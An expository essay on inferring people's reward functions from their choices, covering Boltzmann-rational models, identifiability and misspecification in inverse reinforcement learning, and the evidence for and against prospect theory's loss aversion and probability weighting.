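# Prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting in the inference of preferences from choices

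## How a reward function is inferred from choices

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from their choices. Economists have practised it since the 1970s, and computer scientists took it up around 2000. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists typical uses: a labour economist studies which job offers workers accept, a health economist studies treatment decisions to learn how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer watches expert drivers to build a car that drives as they do. Each is trying to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person values it. Economists call this "utility".

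*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An analyst who fits a model to this person's record will predict the next day's smoking correctly almost every time. But if the analyst then reads the fitted numbers as the person's values, smoking ranks above not smoking, which the person denies. The person may be mistaken about their own wishes, but the analyst cannot tell from the smoking record whether they are.

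An analyst can predict behaviour under unchanged conditions by copying its past pattern, but needs to know people's values when conditions change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car buyers want and computed from that how they would behave under other tax rates, as described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). Evans and colleagues give the same reason for learning rewards in slides for a talk on the smoker paper, where they describe the reward function as an enduring cause of behaviour and the behaviour as a contingent effect. Any error in the reward function also carries over to the new conditions, so a shopping service that acted on the smoker's inferred values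 would keep ordering cigarettes.

### What the usual model assumes

Inferring values from choices requires an assumption about how values produce choices. This assumption is the behavioural model, and reward inference uses it to work back from observed choices to values.

In the usual behavioural model, a person values a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A gamble with a one-in-four chance of an outcome with a utility of 20, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5. A person who maximises expected utility would choose it over a sure outcome with a utility of 4, but not over one with a utility of 6.

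It uses exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor δ (delta) for each unit of delay. If δ is 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one day away and 8.1 when it is two days away. Moving a reward from day 30 to day 31 reduces its value by a tenth, just as moving it from today to tomorrow does. So a person who discounts this way and prefers a larger reward on day 31 to a smaller one on day 30 will still prefer the larger reward when day 30 arrives.

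Many choices also change which choices come later, and for these both fields use the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that say how likely each next state is given the present state and action, and a reward for each step, together with the discount factor. In a smoker's case the states could be levels of craving and the actions smoking and abstaining. Abstaining today might make a weaker craving tomorrow more likely. The value of an action then includes its consequences:

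value of an action = reward now + δ × expected value of the best action in the next state

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from sequences of actions in an environment of this kind, whose workings the analyst knows. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000. Economists had been estimating very similar models under the name dynamic discrete choice since Rust's 1987 work, and Rawat and Rust show that the two traditions arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of used a 360-million-parameter model to estimate route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

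One more assumption is necessary, because a perfect maximiser with a single best action in a state would take it every time. Real people vary, and one odd choice would refute the whole model. Most analysts therefore add noise. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a precision parameter η (eta):

P(option) = exp(η × value of the option) ÷ sum of exp(η × value) over all options

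*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how choices are fully random at zero precision and become optimal as precision grows without limit. When two options differ in value by 1, the better one is chosen 62 per cent of the time at a precision of η = 0.5, 73 per cent at η = 1 and over 99 per cent at η = 5. The rule goes back to McFadden's logit model of 1973, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the standard model.

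### Running the model backwards

Ramachandran and Amir put the inference in Bayesian form in 2007. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any choices. The behavioural model supplies the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices if a given candidate were true. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(reward function | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward function) × P(reward function)

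The left-hand side is the posterior, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a person picks A over B in 7 of 10 trials. Under the Boltzmann-rational rule the odds of A against B equal the exponential of η times the difference in reward. The observed odds are 7 to 3, so the best-fitting value is

η × (reward of A − reward of B) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

Ten trials leave a good deal of doubt. If η is 1 and the analyst starts with three equally likely candidates (A is better by 1, the two are equal, or B is better by 1), their posterior probabilities after the ten trials are 68, 31 and 1 per cent. If the person chose A in the same proportion over 100 trials, or 70 times, the first candidate would have a probability above 99.9 per cent.

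All of this depended on setting the precision, η, to 1. The choices determine only the product of precision and reward difference. A precision of 1 with a difference of 0.85 fits them as well as a precision of 0.1 with a difference of 8.5, and more trials of this kind can't separate the two. Someone who picks A nine times in ten may care more about the difference than someone who picks it seven times in ten, or may just choose more carefully. The choices also don't determine the zero point of the rewards, because adding the same amount to both leaves every probability unchanged.

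In practice, analysts assume a value for each person's precision. One standard method, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses as a baseline, fixes this value before fitting any rewards. The assumption is harmless if the analyst only wants to rank one person's options, but comparisons of how strongly two people feel depend on it.

### Random and systematic error

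The Boltzmann-rational rule allows for mistakes, but it assumes that a person choosing between two options is always more likely to pick the better one. The option a person picks most often is therefore inferred to be the one they value most. If the rule is true, the remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks with more data. In the example, the typical error around the estimate of 0.85 is about 0.7 after 10 trials and about 0.07 after 1,000.

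A systematic error pushes choices in the same direction each time, so collecting more of them does not cancel it. Suppose a lighter smoker values abstaining more than smoking by 0.85, in the example's units of precision times reward. With random error alone, this person would smoke on three days in ten. But temptation adds 1.7 to the pull of the cigarette at the moment of choice, so they smoke on seven days in ten. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will estimate a preference of 0.85 for smoking, when the true preference is 0.85 for abstaining. After 1,000 days the estimate is the same, but with a narrow margin of error. The problem is worse for someone who smokes every day, because the fit keeps improving as the assumed liking for cigarettes grows, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

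Evans and colleagues built a small case in which the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions. A simulated diner eats twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe. An analyst who allows only random error concludes that the diner prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. When the researchers allowed for temptation, modelled as hyperbolic discounting, the posterior probability that the diner prefers the cafe was only 0.59. Three meals provide little evidence under any model, and the probability also depended on the prior, rising as the researchers assigned less prior probability to very noisy behaviour.

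The noise can be interpreted in several ways. Kang proves that two of them give the same probabilities. In the economists' interpretation, the person always picks the best option, but small shifts in taste that the analyst cannot see change which option that is. In the other, the person places some value on acting unpredictably. An analyst with only a record of situations and choices cannot tell these apart. Ramachandran and Amir's method uses a third interpretation, in which the variation is error. The formula for a single choice is the same, but the conclusion about the lighter smoker changes. If tastes shift, the person chose well on all ten days, but if the variation is error and the analyst has concluded that the person likes smoking, the three smoke-free days were mistakes.

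### Partial identifiability and misspecification

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formally defines the two problems described above. Partial identifiability means that several reward functions produce exactly the same choices, so no amount of data can distinguish them. It arises even when the behavioural model is correct. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the person actually chooses. The analyst then infers a reward function that would have produced the observed choices under the assumed model, although the person's actual reward function is different.

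Either problem can occur alone. Even if the person choosing between A and B is exactly Boltzmann-rational, the size of the reward difference can't be determined because the precision is unknown. With the lighter smoker, the analyst can fix the precision and get a single answer, but it has the wrong sign.

In sequential problems, partial identifiability goes well beyond a missing unit and zero point, as Rawat and Rust demonstrate. Suppose the precision is 1 and the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the lighter smoker, smoking is then worth ln 0.7, or −0.36, and abstaining is worth ln 0.3, or −1.20. This reward function only restates the observed frequencies, yet it reproduces any behaviour perfectly in the economists' version of the model, where people looking ahead allow for the variation in their own later choices. Under it the future always has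 a value of zero, so each choice depends on the present reward alone.

The fault appears when the environment changes. Suppose a new treatment makes cravings fade faster after a day without cigarettes. A smoker who abstains partly to make later days easier now has more reason to abstain, but the logarithmic reward function predicts no change. Skalse and Abate prove more generally, for the standard behavioural models, that the ambiguity is harmless while the learnt reward is used in the environment that produced the data, but that safe transfer to a new environment cannot be guaranteed.

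Partial identifiability and misspecification also have different remedies. An analyst can reduce partial identifiability by using outside knowledge, such as the true reward of one action in every state, though Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption about that reward distorts the other inferred rewards while the model still fits the data perfectly. The analyst can also observe the same person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different transitions can determine rewards up to an additive constant. That result assumes the behavioural model is correct, so it does not help with misspecification, which requires a better model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate doubt that any such model will ever be complete, and they find that some mild errors in the model lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

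Work on one problem can also make the other worse. A more realistic behavioural model usually has more unknowns, which give the analyst more ways to explain the same choices. Evans and colleagues found this when they modelled a diner who sets out towards the cafe but ends up at a donut shop on the way. Their richer model allowed two explanations, that the diner's choices are very noisy or that the diner did not foresee the temptation.

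Prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting are the best-known proposals for a more realistic model, and they alter different parts of the standard one. For a person who faces risky and delayed outcomes, the standard value of an option is

sum over outcomes of: probability × δ^t × reward

where t is the delay. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, changes the first and last terms: decision weights take the place of the stated probabilities, and people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Hyperbolic discounting changes the middle term, from δ^t to 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. An analyst can keep the Boltzmann-rational rule on top of either, so that random error remains in the model alongside the systematic kind.

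## Prospect theory as a model of risky choice

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published two choices between gambles, with prizes in millions of francs. Many people answer the two in a way that is inconsistent with expected utility theory.

| | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 100 million for certain |
| | B | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
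| Second choice | C | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing |
| | D | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A over B and then D over C. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must assign 500 million less than 1.1 times the utility of 100 million, because 0.11 × u(100) has to exceed 0.10 × u(500). Preferring D to C requires assigning it more than 1.1 times the utility, so no utility function is consistent with both choices.

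The model still fails if choices include random error. A and B differ in expected utility by exactly as much as C and D do, and the Boltzmann-rational rule depends only on that difference, so the share of people who choose A should equal the share who choose C. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, ran a version of this test on 156 money managers, using bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first choice, 68 per cent took a sure $25,000 over a gamble that could pay $75,000. Both options paid $25,000 if the index changed by less than 30 points. For the second choice, they removed that prize from both options, and only 23 per cent still chose the one that had been sure.

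### Gains, losses and the reference point

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people make risky choices, not to prescribe how they should. In the theory, a person first frames the options, which includes settling on a reference point and treating each outcome as a gain or loss relative to it. The person then values the framed options and picks the one they value most.

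Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 25 graduate students shows why the reference point matters. The students considered a coin flip that would win them $50 or lose them $20, then said how large the prize would have to be for a flip with a $50 loss to be equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so they wanted an extra $62 in prize money to make up for an extra $30 of possible loss. Another problem raised all the fixed amounts by $70, which turned the losses into gains. One flip paid $50 or $120, and the other paid $20 or an unknown prize. The median answer was now $149, only $29 more than the first flip's $120 prize. Someone who cared only about final wealth would ask for roughly $30 extra in both problems, since $70 is small compared with most people's total wealth.

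The gain-loss value function gives the felt value v of a gain or loss x. The 1992 formula is

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses

Here α (alpha) sets the curvature and λ (lambda) sets the loss aversion. The researchers fitted the formula to each student separately and found medians of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these medians, a gain of $100 has a felt value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a felt value of −129.5.

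An exponent below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point. A gain of $200 has a felt value of 105.9, less than twice that of $100. On its own, diminishing sensitivity makes a person prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $200. A loss of $200 likewise hurts less than twice as much as a loss of $100, so an even chance of losing $200 is more bearable than a sure loss of $100.

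### Probability weighting

Diminishing sensitivity also applies to probabilities, but these have two natural boundaries, impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10 per cent, or from 90 to 100 per cent, affects people more than raising it from 30 to 40 per cent. The theory represents this with a weighting function w that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle:

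w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ (gamma) is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which give these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 0.850 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

Decision weights are distinct from beliefs about probability. Someone who knows that a lottery ticket has a one in a hundred chance of winning can still give the prize five times the weight that its probability warrants.

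### Why the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities

The 1979 version applied a weighting function to the probability of each outcome separately, which can give a worse gamble a higher value. For example, a 20 per cent chance of $100 dominates a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of $100 and a 10 per cent chance of $99. This means that the first gamble is at least as likely to pay at least any given amount, and more likely for some amounts. But two 10 per cent chances, weighted separately, count for more than one 20 per cent chance. On the 1992 curve, each 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.186 and the 20 per cent chance has a weight of 0.261, so the second gamble gets a value of 21.3 and the first only 15.0.

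Kahneman and Tversky's original remedy was to assume that people discard an option before valuing it if they can see that another dominates it. Some critics objected to this extra step. The 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, makes it unnecessary by adopting an idea that the economist John Quiggin had published in 1982. The person ranks the outcomes, and the weight of each gain depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

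weight of a gain = w(probability of at least this gain) − w(probability of a larger gain)

In the split gamble, $100 keeps its weight of 0.186, but the weight of $99 is only the difference between w(0.20) and w(0.10), which is 0.074. The split gamble is now worth 14.97, and the plain gamble, which is the better one, is worth 15.01.

The value of any gamble with only gains can be built up in steps from zero. Each step from one prize to the next adds the increase in felt value, multiplied by w of the probability of winning at least the higher prize. Because w always rises with probability, a better chance of reaching any step can only raise the total. Losses are handled the same way, starting from the worst one, with their own weighting function.

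The repair leaves the cumulative version unable to explain a result from Tversky and Kahneman's earlier experiments, in which people chose dominated gambles when the wording hid the dominance.

Probability weighting can explain the Allais pattern. The 1 per cent chance of nothing in option B lowers the chance of winning something from 100 to 99 per cent, which reduces the weight by 0.088. Moving from an 11 to a 10 per cent chance of winning reduces it by only 0.009. With these weights, a person will choose A and D if 500 million feels between 1.05 and 1.47 times as good as 100 million. Under expected utility, no ratio would lead a person to choose both. However, with the median exponent of 0.88, 500 million feels 4.1 times as good, and a person would choose B. An exponent estimated from prizes of a few hundred dollars evidently can't be applied to prizes this large.

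### Pricing gambles with the 1992 estimates

The median estimates came mostly from the prices that the 25 students put on gambles. A computer showed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven amounts narrowed the range, and the midpoint between the lowest accepted and the highest rejected amount was the price. The students received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat payment by citing earlier experiments in which paying people according to their choices had made little difference.

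A 1 per cent chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $1. Its decision weight is 0.055, so its felt value is 0.055 × 100^0.88, or 3.18. A sure gain of $3.72 has the same felt value, so that is the most the person would give up for the chance. With the same decision weight but a linear value function, the chance would be worth $5.53. The curvature of the value function lowers this to $3.72, because a gain of $100 feels less than 100 times as good as a gain of $1.

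For a 1 per cent chance of losing $100, the weight is 0.040, and the person would pay about $2.55 to avoid the risk. Loss aversion does not affect this figure, because the payment is also a loss and λ cancels from both sides.

Loss aversion does matter for a gamble that mixes gains and losses. Suppose a coin flip may lose the person $100. They accept it only if the possible win G satisfies

0.421 × G^0.88 ≥ 2.25 × 0.454 × 100^0.88

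which requires G to be at least about $274. The students themselves asked for less. Their median answer to exactly this question was $202, so the formula overstates their reluctance by about a third. Fitting the formula to the students' median answers gave nearly the same parameters as taking the medians of their individual estimates, so the gap probably does not come from averaging over different people.

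Loss aversion can also make people turn down a favourable gamble with small stakes. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, a player rolls a die, receives the number in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. On average the player gains 50 cents. Under the median estimates, the possible gains have a value of 1.64 and the possible losses −3.08, so the player would pay about 60 cents to get out of the game.

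### The fourfold pattern

The two cases with a 1 per cent chance show risk seeking for an unlikely gain and risk aversion for an unlikely loss. People pay more than the expected value both for a lottery ticket and for insurance. When the gain or loss is likely, the attitudes reverse. The next table compares the formula's prices with the students' median prices:

| Gamble | Expected value | Price by the formula | Students' median price | Attitude |
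|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | risk seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | risk averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | risk averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | risk seeking |

In the last row, a person with a 95 per cent chance of losing $100 would pay no more than $83 or $84 to avoid the risk. They would rather gamble than accept a sure loss of $90, even though the gamble loses $95 on average. The low weight on a 95 per cent chance and the curvature of the value function both make the gamble more attractive. For unlikely outcomes the two have opposite effects, and the high weight on small probabilities has the larger one.

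This is the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, and Tversky and Kahneman found all of it in 22 of the 25 students. Under expected utility, a single curve would have to explain both buying a lottery ticket and refusing a good bet. The pattern describes the direction of people's choices better than any individual's prices, which were noisy. When students priced the same gamble again in another session, the correlation between the two sets of prices averaged only 0.55. Students who were more risk averse about likely gains tended to be more risk seeking about likely losses, though the correlation was weak (−0.18), so there was no general trait of caution. According to the research blog Data Colada, dozens of studies, possibly hundreds, have replicated the pattern for unlikely gains and losses, though its cause is now in dispute.

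The formula is least reliable for very small probabilities. It implies that doubling the prize doubles the price of a gamble, so a 1 per cent chance should be worth $7.45 if the prize is $200 and $14.89 if it is $400. The students' median prices were $10 and $12. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and they warned that people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it.

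### What the theory leaves open

Prospect theory does not model random error in choices, so the analyst has to add a rule for it, such as the Boltzmann-rational one. The theory also allows the weights to depend on where the uncertainty comes from, so a weighting curve estimated from stated probabilities may not hold for a football match or a medical diagnosis. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961, for example, that people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions.

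The theory's largest gap is the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of framing, and a small shift in the reference point can reverse a predicted choice even when the bets and the person's tastes stay the same. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, describe a person who finds a betting coupon. The coupon alone buys a 95 per cent chance of €20. With €5 of the person's own money added, it instead buys a 51 per cent chance of €55, a 5 per cent chance of €5 and a 44 per cent chance of nothing. The riskier bet is better on average, at €23.30 after the stake against €19. Cumulative prospect theory predicts the safer bet if the person counts the €5 as a possible loss. But if the person has already written off the €5 and measures everything from there, no outcome is a loss,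 and the riskier bet scores higher under the 1992 median parameters, at 14.6 against 14.3.

Most applications take the reference point to be what the person currently has. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed instead that it is what the person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, however little they had before. A shopkeeper who sells a pair of shoes does not feel the loss of the shoes, because they planned to sell them. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that most experiments that seem to support the status quo as the reference point are consistent with both ideas, because the participants probably expected to keep what they had.

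In their model, the utility of an outcome c to a person with reference point r has two parts:

utility = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

The first part, m, is consumption utility, the value of the outcome itself. The second part applies a function μ (mu), which has the properties of the gain-loss value function, to the difference between what the person got and what they expected. If the person expected a gamble, they compare the outcome with each of the gamble's possible results and average the comparisons. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100, and the loss counts for more.

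This creates a circle. Lecture slides from Columbia University illustrate it with a job that might pay $50,000 or $100,000. Whether someone wants the job depends on what they expect to earn, which in turn depends on whether they will take it. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore require a plan that the person would carry out once they expected to, and they call such a plan a personal equilibrium.

When people judge gains and losses against what they expected, more than one plan can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a buyer who, on top of consumption utility, gives gains a weight of 1 and losses a weight of 2.25. If the buyer expected to buy, leaving without the shoes would feel like a loss, and they would pay up to $162.50. If they expected not to buy, the payment would feel like a loss, and they would pay no more than about $61.50. At a price of $120, both plans are therefore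 self-fulfilling. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the self-fulfilling plan with the highest expected utility, which here is not buying. When nothing is uncertain, this rule always leads people to maximise consumption utility alone. Without this rule, an analyst who sees the buyer pay $120 can't conclude that the shoes are worth that much to them.

Under uncertainty, expectations affect choices even with the rule in place. A shopper who thought a low price was likely has grown attached to the idea of owning the shoes, and will pay more if the price turns out to be high. But the lower the prices the shopper expected, the more a high price feels like a loss, and the less they will pay. To predict the purchase, an analyst therefore needs to know how likely the shopper thought they were to buy the shoes and what prices they expected.

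The proposal replaces a free choice of reference point with a rule, but Kőszegi and Rabin concede that the analyst still has to judge which expectations count as recent. They also leave out probability weighting for simplicity, while acknowledging the clear evidence for it, so their model does not completely replace the 1992 theory. An analyst also can't simply move the estimate of 2.25 from one model to the other, because consumption utility counts gains and losses equally. If a gain has equal weight in consumption utility and in μ, a factor of 2.25 inside μ makes a small loss only about 1.6 times as important overall as a gain of the same size.

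## How well prospect theory describes human choices

Kahneman and Tversky based the 1979 theory on short hypothetical problems. In one, 80 per cent of participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same way both times, because dividing both probabilities by the same number doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility.

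Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with amounts converted to current local currency. Every participant answered every problem. The researchers replicated the original result on 94 per cent of the problems, though some effects were weaker. They also replicated 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems that the theory predicts.

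Careless answers can't easily explain these majorities, since people who pick at random push the split towards 50:50. But a replication of this kind mainly confirms the direction of people's choices. An analyst who wants to infer values also needs the size of each effect, which is much less certain.

### The size of loss aversion

The usual figure for loss aversion, λ = 2.25, is the median from Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students, and finance researchers still use it in their simulations. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

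That interval is narrow because it describes the average of the literature, and single articles differ far more. In the working-paper version of *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) fitted a skewed distribution to the articles' averages, which implies that about 95 per cent of articles would report a λ between 0.9 and 3.8. A value below 1 means that gains count for more than losses.

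People within a study also differ considerably. In the 85 cases where the researchers had both the mean and the median of participants' individual estimates, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few participants with very high values pulled the means upwards. A single number for a typical person should therefore be nearer the medians.

Two earlier meta-analyses produced lower figures. In 2018, Walasek and colleagues found an average of 1.31 from 19 estimates. In 2014, Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 from 109 estimates, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies.

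The methods differ enough to account for much of the gap. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments that had raw data available and tested gambles mixing gains and losses. They fitted the same version of cumulative prospect theory, with equal curvature for gains and losses, to every dataset. Brown and colleagues took the numbers that each article reported, whatever model produced them. The choice of model can affect the estimate of λ because λ, the curvature and the probability weights can partly compensate for one another when fitted together. Neumann and Böckenholt studied shoppers choosing between brands, where a loss may be a price above the one the shopper had in mind. Still, Brown and colleagues found that few features of study design correlated substantially with the estimates in their own collection, so nobody has fully explained the variation.

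The value used for λ affects which bets a person is predicted to accept. Suppose someone weights probabilities correctly, has a linear value function (α = 1), and is offered a coin flip that could lose them $100. To accept, they would need a possible win of $131 if their λ is 1.31, and about $196 if it is 1.955.

Results may also depend on who takes part. About half the studies in the 2021 working paper recruited from universities. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) instead measured attitudes to losses in representative surveys of 3,000 Americans. Around half the participants were loss tolerant, and many accepted gambles that lose money on average. Experts had predicted that 70 to 90 per cent would be loss averse. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which suggests that student samples overstate how widespread it is.

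It is also unclear how far the gain-loss value function applies outside gambling. Prospect theory gives it opposite curvature for gains and losses. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, looked for this reversal in choices without risk and did not find it. Wakker (2022), in *Transforming Ordinal Riskless Utility into Cardinal Risky Utility*, replied that riskless choices reveal only the order in which a person ranks the options. Many differently curved functions produce the same order, so a single function can still fit both kinds of choice. If Wakker is right, an analyst can't infer the curvature from a person's ordinary purchases and needs to observe their choices between gambles.

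### Whether weights depend on rank

In the 1992 version of the theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger tested this assumption in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), and *Econometrica* published the work in 2020.

Suppose a gamble offers a 40 per cent chance of a prize X, a 30 per cent chance of Y and a 30 per cent chance of Z, where Z is the smallest. If Y rises by a few dollars, the amount a person would give up in Z to compensate depends on the weight of Y relative to the weight of Z. If X falls from just above Y to just below it, the probabilities stay the same, but Y becomes the best prize instead of the second best. On the 1992 curve for gains, the weight of Y rises from w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.164 to w(0.3) = 0.318. The weight of Z does not change, so the person should now give up almost twice as much in Z for the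 same increase in Y.

Bernheim and Sprenger found that the relative weights changed by between −3 and +3 per cent when the ranks changed. They also changed the probabilities themselves and found that participants clearly distorted them, so too little distortion cannot explain why rank made little difference.

If probability weights don't depend on the rank of the outcomes, the theory again predicts that people will sometimes prefer a dominated gamble. Bernheim and Sprenger also tested this prediction, and it failed. They suggested that people dislike gambles with many possible outcomes, which would offset the attraction of splitting one prize into two.

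Abdellaoui, Li, Wakker and Wu replied in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim and Sprenger's Experiment* (2020) that the experiment had measured participants' shortcuts rather than their preferences. For example, a participant who ignores X and compares only the two prizes that change will give the same answer whatever X's rank. Bernheim and Sprenger published a response to Wakker's criticisms in 2023.

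The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of what people prefer. It is less useful to an analyst who wants to predict answers to questions like these, since the rank-dependent formula gets them wrong whether or not a shortcut causes the errors. The dispute matters mainly for gambles with three or more outcomes, because the original and cumulative versions use the same formula for two gains or two losses, as Brown and colleagues explain.

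### Described and experienced probabilities

In nearly all these experiments, participants read the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people often learn them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave one group of students written descriptions of two options. A second group sampled each option on a computer as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

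In the first group, 48 per cent chose a 10 per cent chance of 32 points over a sure 3 points, compared with 20 per cent of the second group, who had sampled the outcomes. When the gamble was an 80 per cent chance of 4 points, 36 per cent of the first group and 88 per cent of the second chose it over the sure 3. The students who had sampled chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, whereas prospect theory predicts that people give rare outcomes too much weight when gambles are described to them.

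Much of the difference comes from sampling error. The students typically drew about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option, and seven draws will miss a one-in-ten prize 48 per cent of the time. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of the gap remained when sampling error was close to zero. It also found signs that people weight experienced probabilities differently from described ones when they choose between a safe and a risky option.

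An analyst who observes a commuter or a shopper therefore can't simply apply the 1992 weights to the true probabilities. A commuter who ignores a rare traffic jam may never have been in one. In that case the commuter's beliefs are wrong, and an analyst who fits a probability weighting function to the choices would mistake this error for an attitude to risk.

### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns described by prospect theory can arise without risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. One set had 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 empty boxes. As a lottery, it paid the contents of one box opened at random, a 90 per cent chance of $25. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who values the mirror at $18 would accept a sure $20 in its place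 and lose $2.50.

The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued 12 lotteries in one block and the 12 matching mirrors in another, by choosing between the boxes and a list of alternatives. The order of the blocks was random, and participants didn't know during the first block that a second would follow. The fourfold pattern appeared about as strongly in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

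Loss aversion appeared as well. In one task, half the boxes held a loss of $10 and half held a gain that rose from row to row. The mirror pays a sure profit once the gain exceeds $10, but participants tended to require a larger gain than that before they preferred the mirror to nothing. Participants who made the largest errors on the mirrors also tended to depart furthest from expected value on the lotteries. Oprea obtained similar results with students, with easier arithmetic, and with another way of eliciting values. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is error caused by the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth.

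Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Before giving their valuations, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery pays and four about how a mirror pays, and three quarters of them made at least one mistake. Simonsohn reported on Data Colada that, among participants who made no mistakes, the median valuation of the mirrors equalled their expected value, while the median valuations of the lotteries followed prospect theory.

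The critics also counted participants who gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance of it. About 3 per cent did so in earlier experiments, compared with 21 per cent in Oprea's. Even among participants who had made no mistakes on the questions, the figure was 12.4 per cent.

Careless answers can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts when people state their values by choosing a row from a list. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25. Four in five participants value a mirror correctly, and the fifth picks a row at random, which gives $12.50 on average. The mean valuation is then $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. The group appears to overvalue the unlikely gain and undervalue the likely one, although nobody in it weights probabilities. The medians stay at $2.50 and $22.50.

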